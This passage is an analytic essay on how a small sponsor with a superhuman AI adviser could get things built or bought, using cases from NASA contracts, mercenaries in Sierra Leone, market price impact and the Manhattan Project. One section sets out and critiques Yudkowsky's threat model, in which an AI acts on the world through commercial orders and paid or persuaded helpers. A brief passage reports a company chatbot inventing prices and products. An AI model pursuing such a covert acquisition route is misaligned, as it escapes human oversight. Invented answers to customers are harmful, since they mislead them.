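| First estimate, more commercial approach | 1,659 |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | 1,383 |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | 443 |
| What SpaceX spent on the Falcon 9 | about 300 |

(NASA's summary puts the second figure at 1,695, but its own breakdown adds up to 1,659, so someone probably transposed two digits.)

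Zapata's estimate of a roughly tenfold saving is too high because it compares SpaceX's spending with the first row. NASA revised its estimates after its staff visited SpaceX and learned, among other things, that the rocket reused more existing hardware than they had assumed. The revised cost-plus estimate is about three and a half times what SpaceX spent on both rockets. Part of the gap between the two revised estimates arises because the fixed-price one leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a contingency reserve. Without those items, the cost-plus estimate falls to about $900 million, twice the fixed-price one.

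Even that difference is partly an assumption, because NASA's analysts estimated the cost of a fixed-price project by setting the model to assume no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and lean management. The model estimates the savings from those conditions but doesn't test whether a fixed-price contract produces them. NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX's costs were so far below the agency's estimates.

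SpaceX's own explanation was that it had fewer employees, fewer layers of management and less infrastructure. It also estimated that every dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor cost it $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. If so, NASA saved money by hiring a company that avoided subcontracting. In Coase's terms, SpaceX found it cheaper to make rocket parts within the firm than to buy them on the market.

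Later results support the claim that NASA saved money, whatever the exact amount. Zapata calculated that by June 2017 NASA had paid its two cargo companies roughly $89,000 and $135,000 per kilogram delivered, counting failed launches, compared with about $272,000 on the Shuttle. NASA's own management costs were about 4 or 5 per cent of what it paid the companies, compared with the usual 13 per cent. Rocketplane Kistler, a company NASA funded early, never finished its vehicle.

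Delivering cargo to the station suited contracting out unusually well. Delivery was easy to verify, several companies wanted the work, and a rocket that can reach the station can also launch satellites for other customers.

### Starliner, under the same kind of contract

In 2014 NASA again used fixed-price contracts, this time for carrying astronauts, and awarded $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX. Both companies agreed to be ready by 2017. NASA certified SpaceX's capsule to carry crews in 2020, three years late. It has not yet certified Boeing's capsule, Starliner, and does not expect to before 2027, according to a June 2026 audit by its inspector general, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

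The fixed price protected NASA's budget much better than its schedule. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Boeing's extra costs passed $2 billion in 2025 and that the company absorbed most of them. This protection works only if the contractor can afford the loss. Boeing (2025) reported that its defence and space division lost $5.4 billion in 2024, partly on this programme, but the company stayed in business. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left NASA with an unfinished capsule.

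The price was not entirely fixed either. NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy* reports that in 2019 the auditors objected to $187 million that NASA had paid Boeing to speed up. NASA has since spent $17 million to bring forward SpaceX flights in place of Starliner's, and the 2026 audit questioned a further $127.9 million in payments to Boeing.

Starliner's first test flight, in December 2019, went wrong because of a clock error. In 2021, before the second test flight, 13 of the 24 valves controlling the oxidiser, which the thrusters need to burn their fuel, would not open. In June 2024, as the capsule carried two astronauts towards the space station, five thrusters shut down and it was briefly not fully controllable. The crew docked safely, but NASA sent Starliner home empty and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

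In 2015 NASA had advertised the partnership as one that gave its engineers "insight into a company's development process". Investigators of the 2024 flight found instead that NASA's hands-off contract had limited its insight, and that Boeing had relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough, as SpaceQ (2026) reports. They also found that, from early in the design, the thrusters that bring the capsule out of orbit had lacked the backup that NASA required. Nobody noticed until shortly before the crewed launch. In a letter to staff that NASASpaceflight (2026) published, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the design compromises had gone "beyond NASA's complete understanding".

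The contract gave NASA limited rights to Boeing's data from flight-simulator training, but NASA did not use them. The auditors say NASA was overconfident in Boeing, which had long experience in spaceflight and was using parts that had already flown. So NASA accepted unrealistic schedules.

NASA had hired two competing companies so that it would never depend on one, and it now admits that its wish to keep both influenced engineering and operational decisions during the flight. A buyer with only two suppliers has more reason to make excuses for the worse one than a buyer with dozens, who can easily drop it.

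SpaceX, however, did the same job for the same customer on the same kind of contract for $1.6 billion less. NASA has had a working service since 2020 because it hired two contractors and one of them delivered. A sponsor can sometimes hire a leaner organisation than its own, so the objection about rented bureaucracy is too strong as a general rule. But in 2014 NASA had more confidence in the contractor that failed, even though it knew far more about spacecraft than most sponsors know about what they buy. Isaacman now wants the agency to rebuild its own engineering staff and rely less on outside engineers. A buyer that wants to judge its contractors has to keep some of the organisation that contracting out was supposed to replace.

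### Soldiers for hire in Sierra Leone

Early in 1995 the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), a rebel army, came within about 20 kilometres of Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. The country's military government could not rely on its own troops, some of whom worked with the rebels. It hired Executive Outcomes, a private military company founded in South Africa by a former army officer, Eeben Barlow.

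The company arrived in March 1995, reorganised the army and set out to end the siege of Freetown, recover the diamond mines and destroy the rebels' headquarters. It had largely succeeded by early 1996, according to Polity (2014). Its force was small, and although nobody has established the exact number, a report quoted in Peace Accords Matrix's *Paramilitary Groups* put it at 250 when the rebels were closest to the capital. In 1996 the country held its first multi-party election for 29 years and chose Ahmad Tejan Kabbah as president. The vote probably could not have taken place in a besieged city, although the military government also had to agree to it.

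Executive Outcomes is probably the best case for using contractors in place of a failing institution. Within a year, a few hundred outsiders did what a national army had not managed. They were quick partly because South Africa's army had already spent years training them. Many of them needed work after apartheid ended, and Executive Outcomes, like Lockheed, could lend out skills that somebody else had paid for.

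The company's presence then became an obstacle to peace. By the end of May 1996 the government and the RUF had agreed on 26 of the 28 provisions of a settlement, according to Refworld's *Sierra Leone*. They still disagreed about when the rebels would disarm and when foreign troops, Executive Outcomes in particular, would leave. The company's pay also caused difficulties. It left around the end of January 1997, but an affiliate stayed to guard the mines.

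In May 1997 soldiers overthrew Kabbah. Days later, *Sierra Leone's Faustian bargain* (Pech and Hassan, 1997) reported that he had still not replied to Executive Outcomes' offer of a protection force of about 500 men. Full-scale civil war resumed in 1998.

The coup came about four months after the company left, but that doesn't prove that its departure caused the coup. The offer of protection came from a company that wanted the business, and nobody knows whether 500 men would have been enough. But the men who removed Kabbah came from the government's own army, which the contractors had reorganised without making it loyal. A buyer can specify and check a result such as ending a siege, but a lasting government can't be delivered by a set date, and keeping power after taking it requires people who stay.

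### Medvi, a company with two employees

Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, is a much more peaceful example, and the closest yet to a sponsor with an AI and a list of contractors. Matthew Gallagher founded it with $20,000, and his only colleague is his brother. It had 300 customers in its first month and 250,000 by the end of 2025, according to eWeek's *Man Turns $20K and AI Tools Into a $1.8B Telehealth Business*. In 2025 it took in $401 million and kept 16.2 per cent as profit.

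AI tools wrote the website's code and advertising copy, answered customers by chat and voice, and connected the systems. Gallagher did the marketing. Existing telehealth platforms, which offer medical consultations online, supplied the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. The company itself gave the revenue figure to the New York Times, as the trade news site Telehealth & Telecare Aware notes in an article criticising the newspaper's coverage. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* also advises scepticism.

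If the figures are right, Medvi kept about $65 million and paid out about $336 million. Some of that went on advertising and some on drugs, but much of it must have ended up as other people's wages. If only a third did, at $100,000 per job, Medvi was paying for more than 1,100 jobs at other companies. Its larger competitor Hims & Hers has more than 2,400 employees and a profit margin of 5.5 per cent. Medvi may well be leaner, but the gap between two employees and 2,400 mostly reflects its use of people employed by other companies.

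Medvi's business meets Williamson's conditions fairly well. The platforms serve many sellers, so neither side has to build anything special for the other. This also means any competitor can hire the same doctors and pharmacies, and Medvi can keep mainly its marketing to itself.

Medvi's small size has caused problems too. Its customer-service chatbot invented drug prices and products that the company didn't sell. A minor update once broke the website's checkout, and Gallagher had to run home from a hike to repair it himself.

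In March 2026 the FDA, the US medicines regulator, sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies that sold compounded versions of these drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA does not review before sale. The agency accused companies of implying that their products were the same as approved medicines, and of putting their own brand on drugs made by others. Its announcement doesn't name the 30 companies, so it is evidence about the trade, not about Medvi. But the complaint about branding applies to the arrangement itself, in which a customer deals with one company and depends on the care taken by another.

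### What an adviser can do for a buyer

An adviser should make people better buyers. It could write a specification with fewer gaps and work out what a job ought to cost before the bids arrive. Cost estimates have plenty of room to improve, since NASA's first two for the same rocket differed by more than $2 billion. The adviser could also tell the sponsor that even a famous bidder's schedule is unrealistic. Given Boeing's design documents, it might have found the missing backup years earlier. All this lowers the cost of using the market, which by Coase's reasoning should lead companies to buy more and employ fewer people, as Medvi does.

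Bidders can have advisers too. A contractor's AI could write a flawless proposal for work that the contractor cannot do, so a good proposal would be weaker evidence of ability than it is now. The sponsor would have to rely more on samples, tests and past results. The sponsor's adviser also needs the contractor's data, which the contract may not provide. After the 2026 audit, the inspector general recommended that NASA get access to its contractors' simulator tests and delay payments to Boeing until Starliner is certified (Howell, 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). A good adviser might have suggested both in 2014, but Boeing would have had to agree to the terms.

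It is harder to find out whether somebody did the physical work properly. FDA inspectors at GenoGenix, one of the companies that received a letter, saw staff failing to disinfect materials. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* reports that three patients had gone to the emergency room after taking a product the company had compounded, and that an unopened vial from the same batch contained too much bacterial toxin. The company's paperwork might not have shown any of this.

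Suppose a contractor saves an amount c by skipping a step and pays a penalty F if the sponsor catches it, which happens with probability π. Skipping the step does not pay as long as

π × F > c

If the step costs $50,000 and the penalty for skipping it is $1 million, the sponsor has to catch more than one omission in 20 to make skipping unprofitable. But a contractor with only $200,000 cannot pay $1 million, so the sponsor has to catch more than one in four. An adviser may save many visits by choosing which batches to inspect, but somebody still has to go and look, or install instruments whose readings the contractor cannot fake.

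An adviser also cannot create suppliers where few exist. Between the Shuttle's last flight and SpaceX's first crewed one, only Russia could take American astronauts to the International Space Station, and it charged up to $90 million a seat. NASA has since paid several companies so that it would have a choice. Yet both of the American cargo craft now flying depend on the Falcon 9, because the new rocket for one of them is not ready. An adviser might help to design a replacement or find a way to need fewer launches, but a new rocket takes years to build and test. The sponsor is better placed when it needs standard goods, because it can buy them without anyone knowing what they are for.

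## Buying what is needed on open markets

An open-market purchase is an order for standard goods or securities, such as wheat, computers or shares. Unlike a contractor, who has to understand the job, the seller need not know what the purchase is for. A steel merchant, for example, can supply a shipyard and a bridge builder without knowing which is which. A sponsor that buys this way does not have to recruit a team or wait for a contractor's bureaucracy, and it needs to tell almost no one its plans.

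Buying on open markets looks especially promising with a superhuman adviser. If the adviser forecasts prices better than other investors do, the sponsor can get rich by trading on the forecasts and then buy whatever the adviser's plan requires. A few people with a broker and a bank account could do both. But a buyer's own large orders push up the price.

### What a large order does to the price

Economists call this price impact, the movement of a price against a buyer caused by the buyer's own orders. Someone who wants more shares than are on offer at today's price has to pay more to attract further sellers. Large investors therefore split an order into many small ones and spread them over hours or days. When researchers add the small orders back together, they find that the total impact follows a square-root law:

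relative price move = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the size of the whole order, and V is the total amount traded in a day. The daily volatility, σ, is the typical size of a day's price change as a fraction of the price, and Y is a constant near 1. The table uses Y = 1 and a share whose price typically moves 2 per cent a day.

| Size of the order | Price move |
|---|---|
| A hundredth of a day's trading | 0.2% |
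| A tenth of a day's trading | 0.6% |
| One day's trading | 2% |
| 25 days' trading | 10% |

The most thorough test is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024). Sato and Kanazawa used the Tokyo stock exchange's records of every order over almost eight years, tagged so that they could reassemble each trader's large orders. They measured the exponent, which the law puts at 0.5, in 2,299 cases, counting a share separately before and after the exchange updated its system in 2015. The average was 0.489. Their method also gave 0.489 in a simulated market that obeyed the law exactly, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. Y averaged 0.84 across shares but 1.5 when they grouped the orders by trader, so 1 is only a convenient round number.

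*Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports the same pattern in futures on the Eurostoxx share index and in several Paris shares. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reports it in Apple's shares, with Y at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. This evidence is weaker because Vasaikar studied one share and had to guess which orders belonged together. Most such research covers orders worth a fraction of a day's trading, so the figure of 10 per cent for 25 days' trading is an extrapolation.

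One explanation of the law is that few people will sell just above the current price, and more will sell the further it rises. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares one cent up, 200 shares two cents up and 300 shares three cents up. A buyer then has to buy 100 shares to raise the price one cent, 300 to raise it two cents and 600 to raise it three. Over larger moves, the number of shares needed grows roughly with the square of the price increase, so the price increase grows roughly with the square root of the number of shares bought.

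Researchers have not settled whether this is right, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) reports no consensus on the cause of the impact. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), another analysis of Tokyo data, presents evidence that the impact is mechanical, meaning that prices respond to the orders themselves rather than to what other traders think the buyer knows. In that case a sponsor would pay for its impact even if nobody guessed its reasons. The argument continued in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026), which criticises one recent derivation for simply assuming that an order's average effect is about as large as the price's random fluctuations. For the sponsor, the size of the impact matters more than its cause, and the evidence on size is good.

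### What a forecast is worth

Suppose the adviser forecasts that a share will rise by a fraction a, for reasons that have nothing to do with the sponsor's trading. The sponsor buys an amount Q, waits for the rise and sells. Because the price climbs along a square-root curve while the sponsor buys, its average cost is two thirds of the full impact. It loses about the same again when it sells, if the effect of its buying has worn off by then. (If some of the effect lasts, it loses less.) So

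profit = Q × (a − (4/3) × Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V))

A larger order earns the rise on more shares but pays more impact on all of them. The profit is greatest when

Q = V × (a ÷ (2 × Y × σ))²

At that size, price impact takes two thirds of the predicted gain. The table applies the formulas to a share that trades $1 billion a day, again with Y = 1 and volatility of 2 per cent.

| Predicted rise | Best order size | Profit |
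|---|---|---|
| 1% | $62.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 2% | $250 million | $1.7 million |
| 5% | $1.6 billion | $26 million |
| 10% | $6.25 billion | $208 million |

Even a sponsor with a trillion dollars could not earn more than these amounts from these forecasts, because the extra price impact of a larger order would outweigh the extra gain. But the maximum profit grows with the cube of the predicted rise, so doubling the predicted rise multiplies the profit by eight. That favours the workaround argument, since a superhuman adviser should find larger mispricings than anyone else can, and in many markets.

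The forecast also has to concern something people trade, and it has to come true fairly soon, because a share that doubles in ten years returns only about 7 per cent a year. And the price must not already reflect the forecast. If rival investors had advisers of similar quality, most of the opportunities would disappear before the sponsor could use them.

### Renaissance's Medallion fund

The best real example of a small team with an unusual predictive edge is Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, with a few hundred employees. Its Medallion fund uses computer models to trade shares, bonds and commodities. Fortune (2024) gives its average return from 1988 through 2023 as almost 40 per cent a year, after fees that rose to 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the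 Limit Professor Claims* describes an analysis by the finance professor Bradford Cornell, who put the average annual return before fees at 66 per cent for 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. The fund is secretive, so these figures became public through a 2019 book about Simons.

The firm's average gain on each trade was tiny. Charles-Henry Monchau, of the Swiss bank Syz, quotes Robert Mercer, who later became one of the firm's two chief executives, as saying that its predictions were right 50.75 per cent of the time. If every bet wins or loses the same amount, the average gain is 1.5 per cent of the stake. The firm would have about a 7 per cent chance of being behind after 10,000 independent bets, and around a one in a million chance after 100,000. So the method needs a great many trades, each small enough that its effect on the price doesn't wipe out the gain.

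Simons believed the models would stop working if the fund grew too large. He refused new money from clients in 1993, removed all outside investors in 2005, and paid out profits every year to keep the fund from growing. A Bloomberg profile put the fund's size at about $6 billion in July 2007, and Monchau puts the cap at $15 billion.

Because of the payouts, the 40 per cent return does not compound. If Simons had started with $100 million and reinvested everything at that rate for 36 years, he would have ended with about $18 trillion. A fund that stays at $15 billion earns $6 billion a year instead. That is an extraordinary income for so few people, and it would pay for a very large research programme, but it is less than a tenth of the $72 billion that Meta planned to invest in AI in 2025.

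Renaissance also runs bigger funds that outsiders can join, and these have done less well. In 2016, a slow year for Medallion, it gained 25 per cent after its higher fees, while two of the bigger funds gained 21.5 and 10.7 per cent, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). The funds use different strategies, so size may not explain the whole difference.

A better forecaster could exceed Medallion's cap by making larger bets on slower movements in deeper markets, such as currencies and government bonds. Still, Medallion's managers, who had the strongest known trading edge, repeatedly returned money to investors rather than accept a lower return on a larger fund.

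### The grain purchases of 1972

When its wheat harvest was failing in the summer of 1972, the Soviet Union knew better than any foreign seller how much grain it would need. It used that knowledge to buy grain directly, before the price rose.

Luttrell (1973) reports in *The Russian Wheat Deal*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, that the Soviet Union bought about 440 million bushels (12 million tonnes) of American wheat in July and August for roughly $700 million. That was more than total American commercial wheat exports in the previous trading year, and it equalled 30 per cent of an average American harvest. The Soviet agency bought from private exporters, each of which knew only its own part of the total order.

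American officials made this secrecy easier to keep. The Washington Star reported that the Department of Agriculture had suppressed two reports, from July and August, on the Soviet crop failures. It also said the scale of the buying came out only after a trade publication received phone calls from a "John Smith" who claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit. The newspaper could not identify him.

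Even then, traders underestimated how far the price would rise. On 15 August, they could agree to buy wheat for delivery the following May at $1.85 a bushel, but by May farmers were getting $2.71. The average price rose from $1.51 in August 1972 to $4.45 a year later. At that price, the same wheat would have cost the Soviet Union nearly $2 billion.

Luttrell attributes the rise in food prices partly to the purchases, but also to bad harvests in other countries, a sharp fall in Peru's output of fish meal (an animal feed), and exchange-rate changes that made American crops cheaper abroad. He argues that nobody could have foreseen how much the purchases would raise prices. Futures prices support him, because traders with money at stake had expected only a moderate rise.

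The low price also depended on a subsidy. The US government wanted to sell surplus wheat, so it paid exporters the difference between the domestic price and a lower target price for exports. It kept the target low for several weeks after the Soviet buying began. As the American price rose, the subsidy rose with it, and American taxpayers covered much of the increase that the buyer would normally have paid. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that the government had committed more than $300 million in subsidies to these and other export sales, and thought smaller subsidies would have been enough for many of the sales. Luttrell replied that selling cheaply made sense for a government with so much surplus grain.

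To copy the purchase, a sponsor would need a seller's government that subsidises the sale and keeps quiet about it. But the United States suspended its subsidy programme in September 1972, as GAO later recorded, and from September 1973 it required exporters to report their sales every week.

The reporting rule worked badly at first, which gives some support to the view that a clever buyer could repeat the trick. The Federation of American Scientists (1973) pointed out that no reporting system could be precise while exporters sold grain to their own foreign subsidiaries. GAO's *Issues Surrounding the Management of Agricultural Exports* (1977), which reviewed further Soviet purchases in 1974 and 1975, called for fundamental improvements. *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues*, another official review, concluded that the system had failed as an early warning because it gave no information about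 future sales. But by then sellers knew without the system that a large Soviet order was possible, and an exporter who expects one can raise its price before the buyer calls.

### Soviet titanium for the A-12

A buyer can also conceal its identity. A well-known example is the titanium in Lockheed's A-12, a spy plane built to photograph the Soviet Union. Ben Rich of Lockheed's Skunk Works wrote in his memoir that the CIA had bought the metal from the Soviet Union through intermediaries.

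The story is famous, but the evidence for it is thin. Robarge, the CIA's chief historian, repeats it and adds that the Soviet Union had the largest known reserves, but he cites only Rich's memoir. *The Oxcart Story*, an earlier history that McIninch wrote for readers inside the agency, describes titanium as scarce and very costly and names the American company that supplied the alloy. Its passage on titanium does not mention a Soviet purchase. This doesn't refute Rich, since even a secret history may leave out how the agency bought things. But Rich was the aircraft's lead propulsion engineer, so he may not have dealt with the purchase himself. The story is plausible, but neither history gives a quantity or a price.

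Even if every detail is true, Lockheed had more trouble getting good alloy and learning to work it than getting raw metal. Bissell, the CIA's project manager, recalled that the A-12 "practically spawned its own industrial base". About 2,400 machinists, mechanics and fabricators worked on it, and they could do their own milling and forging.

Standard goods caused far less difficulty. For the test site in Nevada, the project obtained three hangars and more than a hundred housing buildings from Navy surplus, and had 25,000 cubic yards of concrete poured for a runway in about ten weeks. The essential facilities were ready by August 1961, when the first aircraft was due, although the aircraft itself was not yet finished.

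### Yudkowsky's argument about commercial orders

The A-12 needed an industrial base that nobody was selling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could do without one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he claims that an AI with no body could act on the physical world through ordinary commerce. Without its technical content, the argument runs as follows:

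1. The AI is far better than people at designing things, and it can send messages to the outside world.
2. Some companies make things to order and deliver them to customers they never meet.
3. A person whom the AI pays or persuades puts the deliveries together, without knowing who wants this done or why.
4. The result is a tool that can make better tools, so the AI soon stops needing companies or helpers.

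Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it would probably think of something better. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. It also mentions a language model that unintentionally drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

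Yudkowsky is worried about an AI that acts for itself. If the AI can only advise, the sponsor would place the orders, which is easier in some ways because the sponsor has a legal name and a bank account. If the argument is right, a sponsor could replace a large staff and a whole chain of suppliers with a few deliveries and one worker. Critics can object to at least three steps in the argument.

Complicated designs that nobody has tested usually fail. If a design has 500 untried features and the adviser is right about each of them 99 per cent of the time, the chance that everything works is 0.99 to the 500th power, or less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky agrees that people rarely get such things right the first time, and much of his case for the danger of AI rests on that fact. He thinks a superintelligence would do better. If it were right about each feature 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance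 that everything works would rise to 61 per cent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, that an AI could build devices that test faster, or run many tests at once because it could easily untangle confusing results. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, an answer written for an AI safety FAQ, adds that simulation and theory can replace some experiments. These are good replies, but running more tests at once does not shorten any single test, and the A-12's summer-welded panels took six or seven weeks to fail.

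Sellers also check their customers. Firms that supply dangerous chemicals or biological materials commonly ask who is buying and for what purpose, and many will not deliver to a private address. Defenders of the argument can answer that sellers check for known dangers, and that a sufficiently inventive design might need nothing that looks suspicious. Nobody can rule that out, but the design would then have to work, be easy to assemble, and use only things that no seller thinks to ask about. Each restriction leaves fewer designs to choose from. Sellers can also use AI for their checks, and it can be less capable than the buyer's if it only has to refuse orders it does not understand.

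Skilled assembly is harder to buy than materials, and good answers did not make up for the novices' lack of skill in the laboratory trial. An adviser might get around this by making the last step simple enough for anyone to do, as makers of flat-pack furniture do, but someone must still do the difficult part beforehand, as the furniture factory does. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a laboratory. If those assistants are skilled, the sponsor has hired a small team, and the limits on small teams apply.

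The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, in which a tool makes better tools. If that step works, none of the limits on buying matters for long, because the sponsor needs to buy only once. Otherwise, the sponsor has to go back to the market and compete with other buyers for everything it wants. No real case comes close to testing this step, and people's opinions of the whole argument depend largely on how likely they think it is to work.

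### Goods that are not there to buy

Money can redirect existing goods much faster than it can create new ones. In 2026 memory chips and electric power are both in short supply, largely because so many companies are building AI data centres at once. New chip factories take years to build, as do most large power stations and the lines that connect them. A sponsor who wants a gigawatt for its own data centre, as much power as the data centre Meta used for its October models, cannot get it by next month at any price unless someone else gives it up.

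Suppose the supply of memory chips is fixed for a year and the sponsor wants a tenth of it. The price has to rise until other buyers cut their purchases by a tenth. If each 1 per cent rise in price cuts their purchases by 0.2 per cent, the price has to rise by about 70 per cent, and the sponsor pays the higher price on its whole order. The square-root law would be a poor guide here because it describes markets in which many people already hold the asset and will sell it for slightly more.

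An adviser can reduce the need for scarce goods, for example by writing software that uses less memory or by finding a site with an unused power connection left by an old factory. It could also have told the sponsor to order chips two years earlier, when they were cheap. Warning of a shortage may be the most valuable kind of advice, because it lets the sponsor avoid both the queue and the higher price, but it helps only if the sponsor had the adviser before the shortage began.

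### Controls, checks and the trail of a large order

Governments can also block sales that sellers want to make. On 4 January 1980, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States suspended shipments of about 18 million tonnes of farm products to the Soviet Union, according to GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact* (1981). That was 50% more than the 1972 wheat deal. The Soviet Union replaced much of the grain from other countries, notably Argentina, so the controls hurt it less than Washington had hoped. Controls work better on goods with few makers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Buyers it refuses have few other sources of chips of the same quality.

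A non-state sponsor meets these controls through the seller, who may ask for a licence, a declaration of what the goods are for, or proof of the buyer's identity. Banks ask similar questions before they move large sums. These checks have little effect on an order for ten computers, but they are a serious obstacle to an order for ten thousand, which is important enough for a person to look at.

Large orders are also visible in the price, though less so than one might expect. Under the square-root law, the impact of an order does not depend on how long the buyer takes, while a price's random movement grows with the square root of time. If the buyer takes a share p of each day's trading, then

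price impact ÷ random movement = Y × √p

A buyer who accounts for a tenth of each day's trading moves the price about a third as much as it would move by chance over the same period, however long the buying continues, so other traders would struggle to notice. At that rate, an order equal to 25 days of total trading takes 250 trading days, or about a year. A sponsor who needs it in a month has to take more than half of all trading, which everybody will see. The sponsor therefore gives up either secrecy or much of the speed, and speed was the reason for avoiding large institutions.

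Purchases also leave records that do not depend on the price. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5 per cent of a listed company's shares generally has to disclose it. Shipments pass through customs, warehouses need leases, and a new data centre needs a grid connection that the power company must plan for. One of these records reveals little, but somebody with a capable AI could compare thousands of them. The progress that gives a sponsor its adviser therefore also makes its purchases easier to trace.

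Governments can avoid such records in ways that private buyers cannot. When the CIA was building its test site for the A-12, Nevada law required the names of contractors' staff who stayed in the state for more than 48 hours to be reported. McIninch writes that the agency's lawyer found that federal employees were exempt, and from then on the agency appointed everyone a contractor sent to the site as a government consultant, which a private sponsor could not do.

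## From one working example to thousands

When a sponsor needs a product that nobody sells, a project to make it can deliver a design, a working example or a steady supply. A design is a set of instructions, such as drawings, a recipe or a program. A working example is one unit that does the job, like the first U-2 in July 1955. A steady supply is a continuing flow of units that ordinary people can make, use and repair after the inventors have moved on.

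Small teams do best at designs and working examples. Designing is mostly thinking, so advice helps with it directly. A working example also takes labor and materials, but a skilled team can correct an imperfect design while building, as Johnson's engineers and mechanics did on the U-2. A factory that makes thousands of units from dozens of suppliers' parts can't do this, because a part altered to fit one unit may not fit the next.

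A steady supply also needs a much higher success rate. If a unit takes 100 steps to make and workers get each step right 99 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of units will be free of faults. A team that needs one good unit will probably have it after about three attempts, but a factory working to the same standard would scrap nearly two units in three. To scrap fewer than one in ten, its workers have to get each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, which usually takes better machines, more inspection and long practice.

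Once a piece of software works, making thousands of copies takes almost no extra work. Lockheed, by contrast, needed thousands of workers to build about one A-12 aircraft a month.

### What the Manhattan Project paid for

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a favourite example of what brilliant people can do when a government lets them work. The most famous of them designed the bombs at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the roughly $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945.

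| Site or purpose | Millions of dollars | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Everything else | 64 | 3% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material for the bombs, took most of the project's workers as well as most of its money. At its peak in mid-1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. The historian Alex Wellerstein charts the workforce on his blog, Restricted Data (2013), where Los Alamos and its related sites account for a couple of thousand people at most. In another post, he remarks that people discuss Los Alamos at length and treat the plants as a mere next step after the theory. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Project Sites*, the physicist Niels Bohr had predicted that nobody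 could build a bomb without turning the whole United States into a factory.

If a superhuman adviser had done all the work of Los Alamos, and all the work the research budget funded, for free, the government would have saved $144 million, or about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Advice that made Oak Ridge and Hanford 10 per cent cheaper would have saved $158 million. Such advice was possible in principle. The government built three different production plants at Oak Ridge, partly because nobody could be sure which would work in time, and the two largest together cost nearly $1 billion. An adviser that knew in advance which would work might have saved a large part of that, but the government would still have needed tens of thousands of builders and operators.

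### The learning curve

Large producers also gain from experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this pattern the learning curve, and researchers have since found it in many products, with different rates. If the first unit costs C, then

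cost of unit n = C × n^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

Here r is the fall in cost with each doubling. If r is 20 per cent, b is about 0.32.

| Units made | Cost of the last unit | Average cost of all units so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 48% | 63% |
| 100 | 23% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 8% |

A small team that makes a handful of units therefore pays the highest unit costs and stops before it has learned much. Adding more small teams doesn't solve the problem if each learns separately. If fifty teams make 20 units each, their units cost on average 52 per cent as much as the first, more than three times the average for a single factory that makes all 1,000.

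An adviser could narrow this gap. If one team found a quicker way to fit a part, the adviser could tell the other 49 the same day, and it might work out many improvements before anyone made a unit. But some of the savings come from practised hands and from machines that pay for themselves only over thousands of units, and the adviser can't pass those from one workshop to another. The curve may also exaggerate the value of experience, because products that get cheaper for other reasons sell more, so their makers produce more of them.

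### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, promised to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months. She wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The initiative, called Replicator, is a test of what a small team can do at the supply stage, because it focused mainly on systems that companies had already developed or nearly finished.

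Hicks and her speechwriter tell the story in *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026). In the summer of 2023, Hicks and one adviser worked out the idea largely between themselves, calling it first "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing". After the launch, the team became a network centred on the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology.

The team did avoid some delay. Pentagon offices normally take one to two years to agree on what commanders need and choose suitable systems, because each office waits for the one before it. Replicator's officials did these steps at the same time, sometimes confirming a requirement together on one secure call. Hicks approved the first systems in December 2023, less than four months after Replicator's launch, and troops received the first deliveries about five months later.

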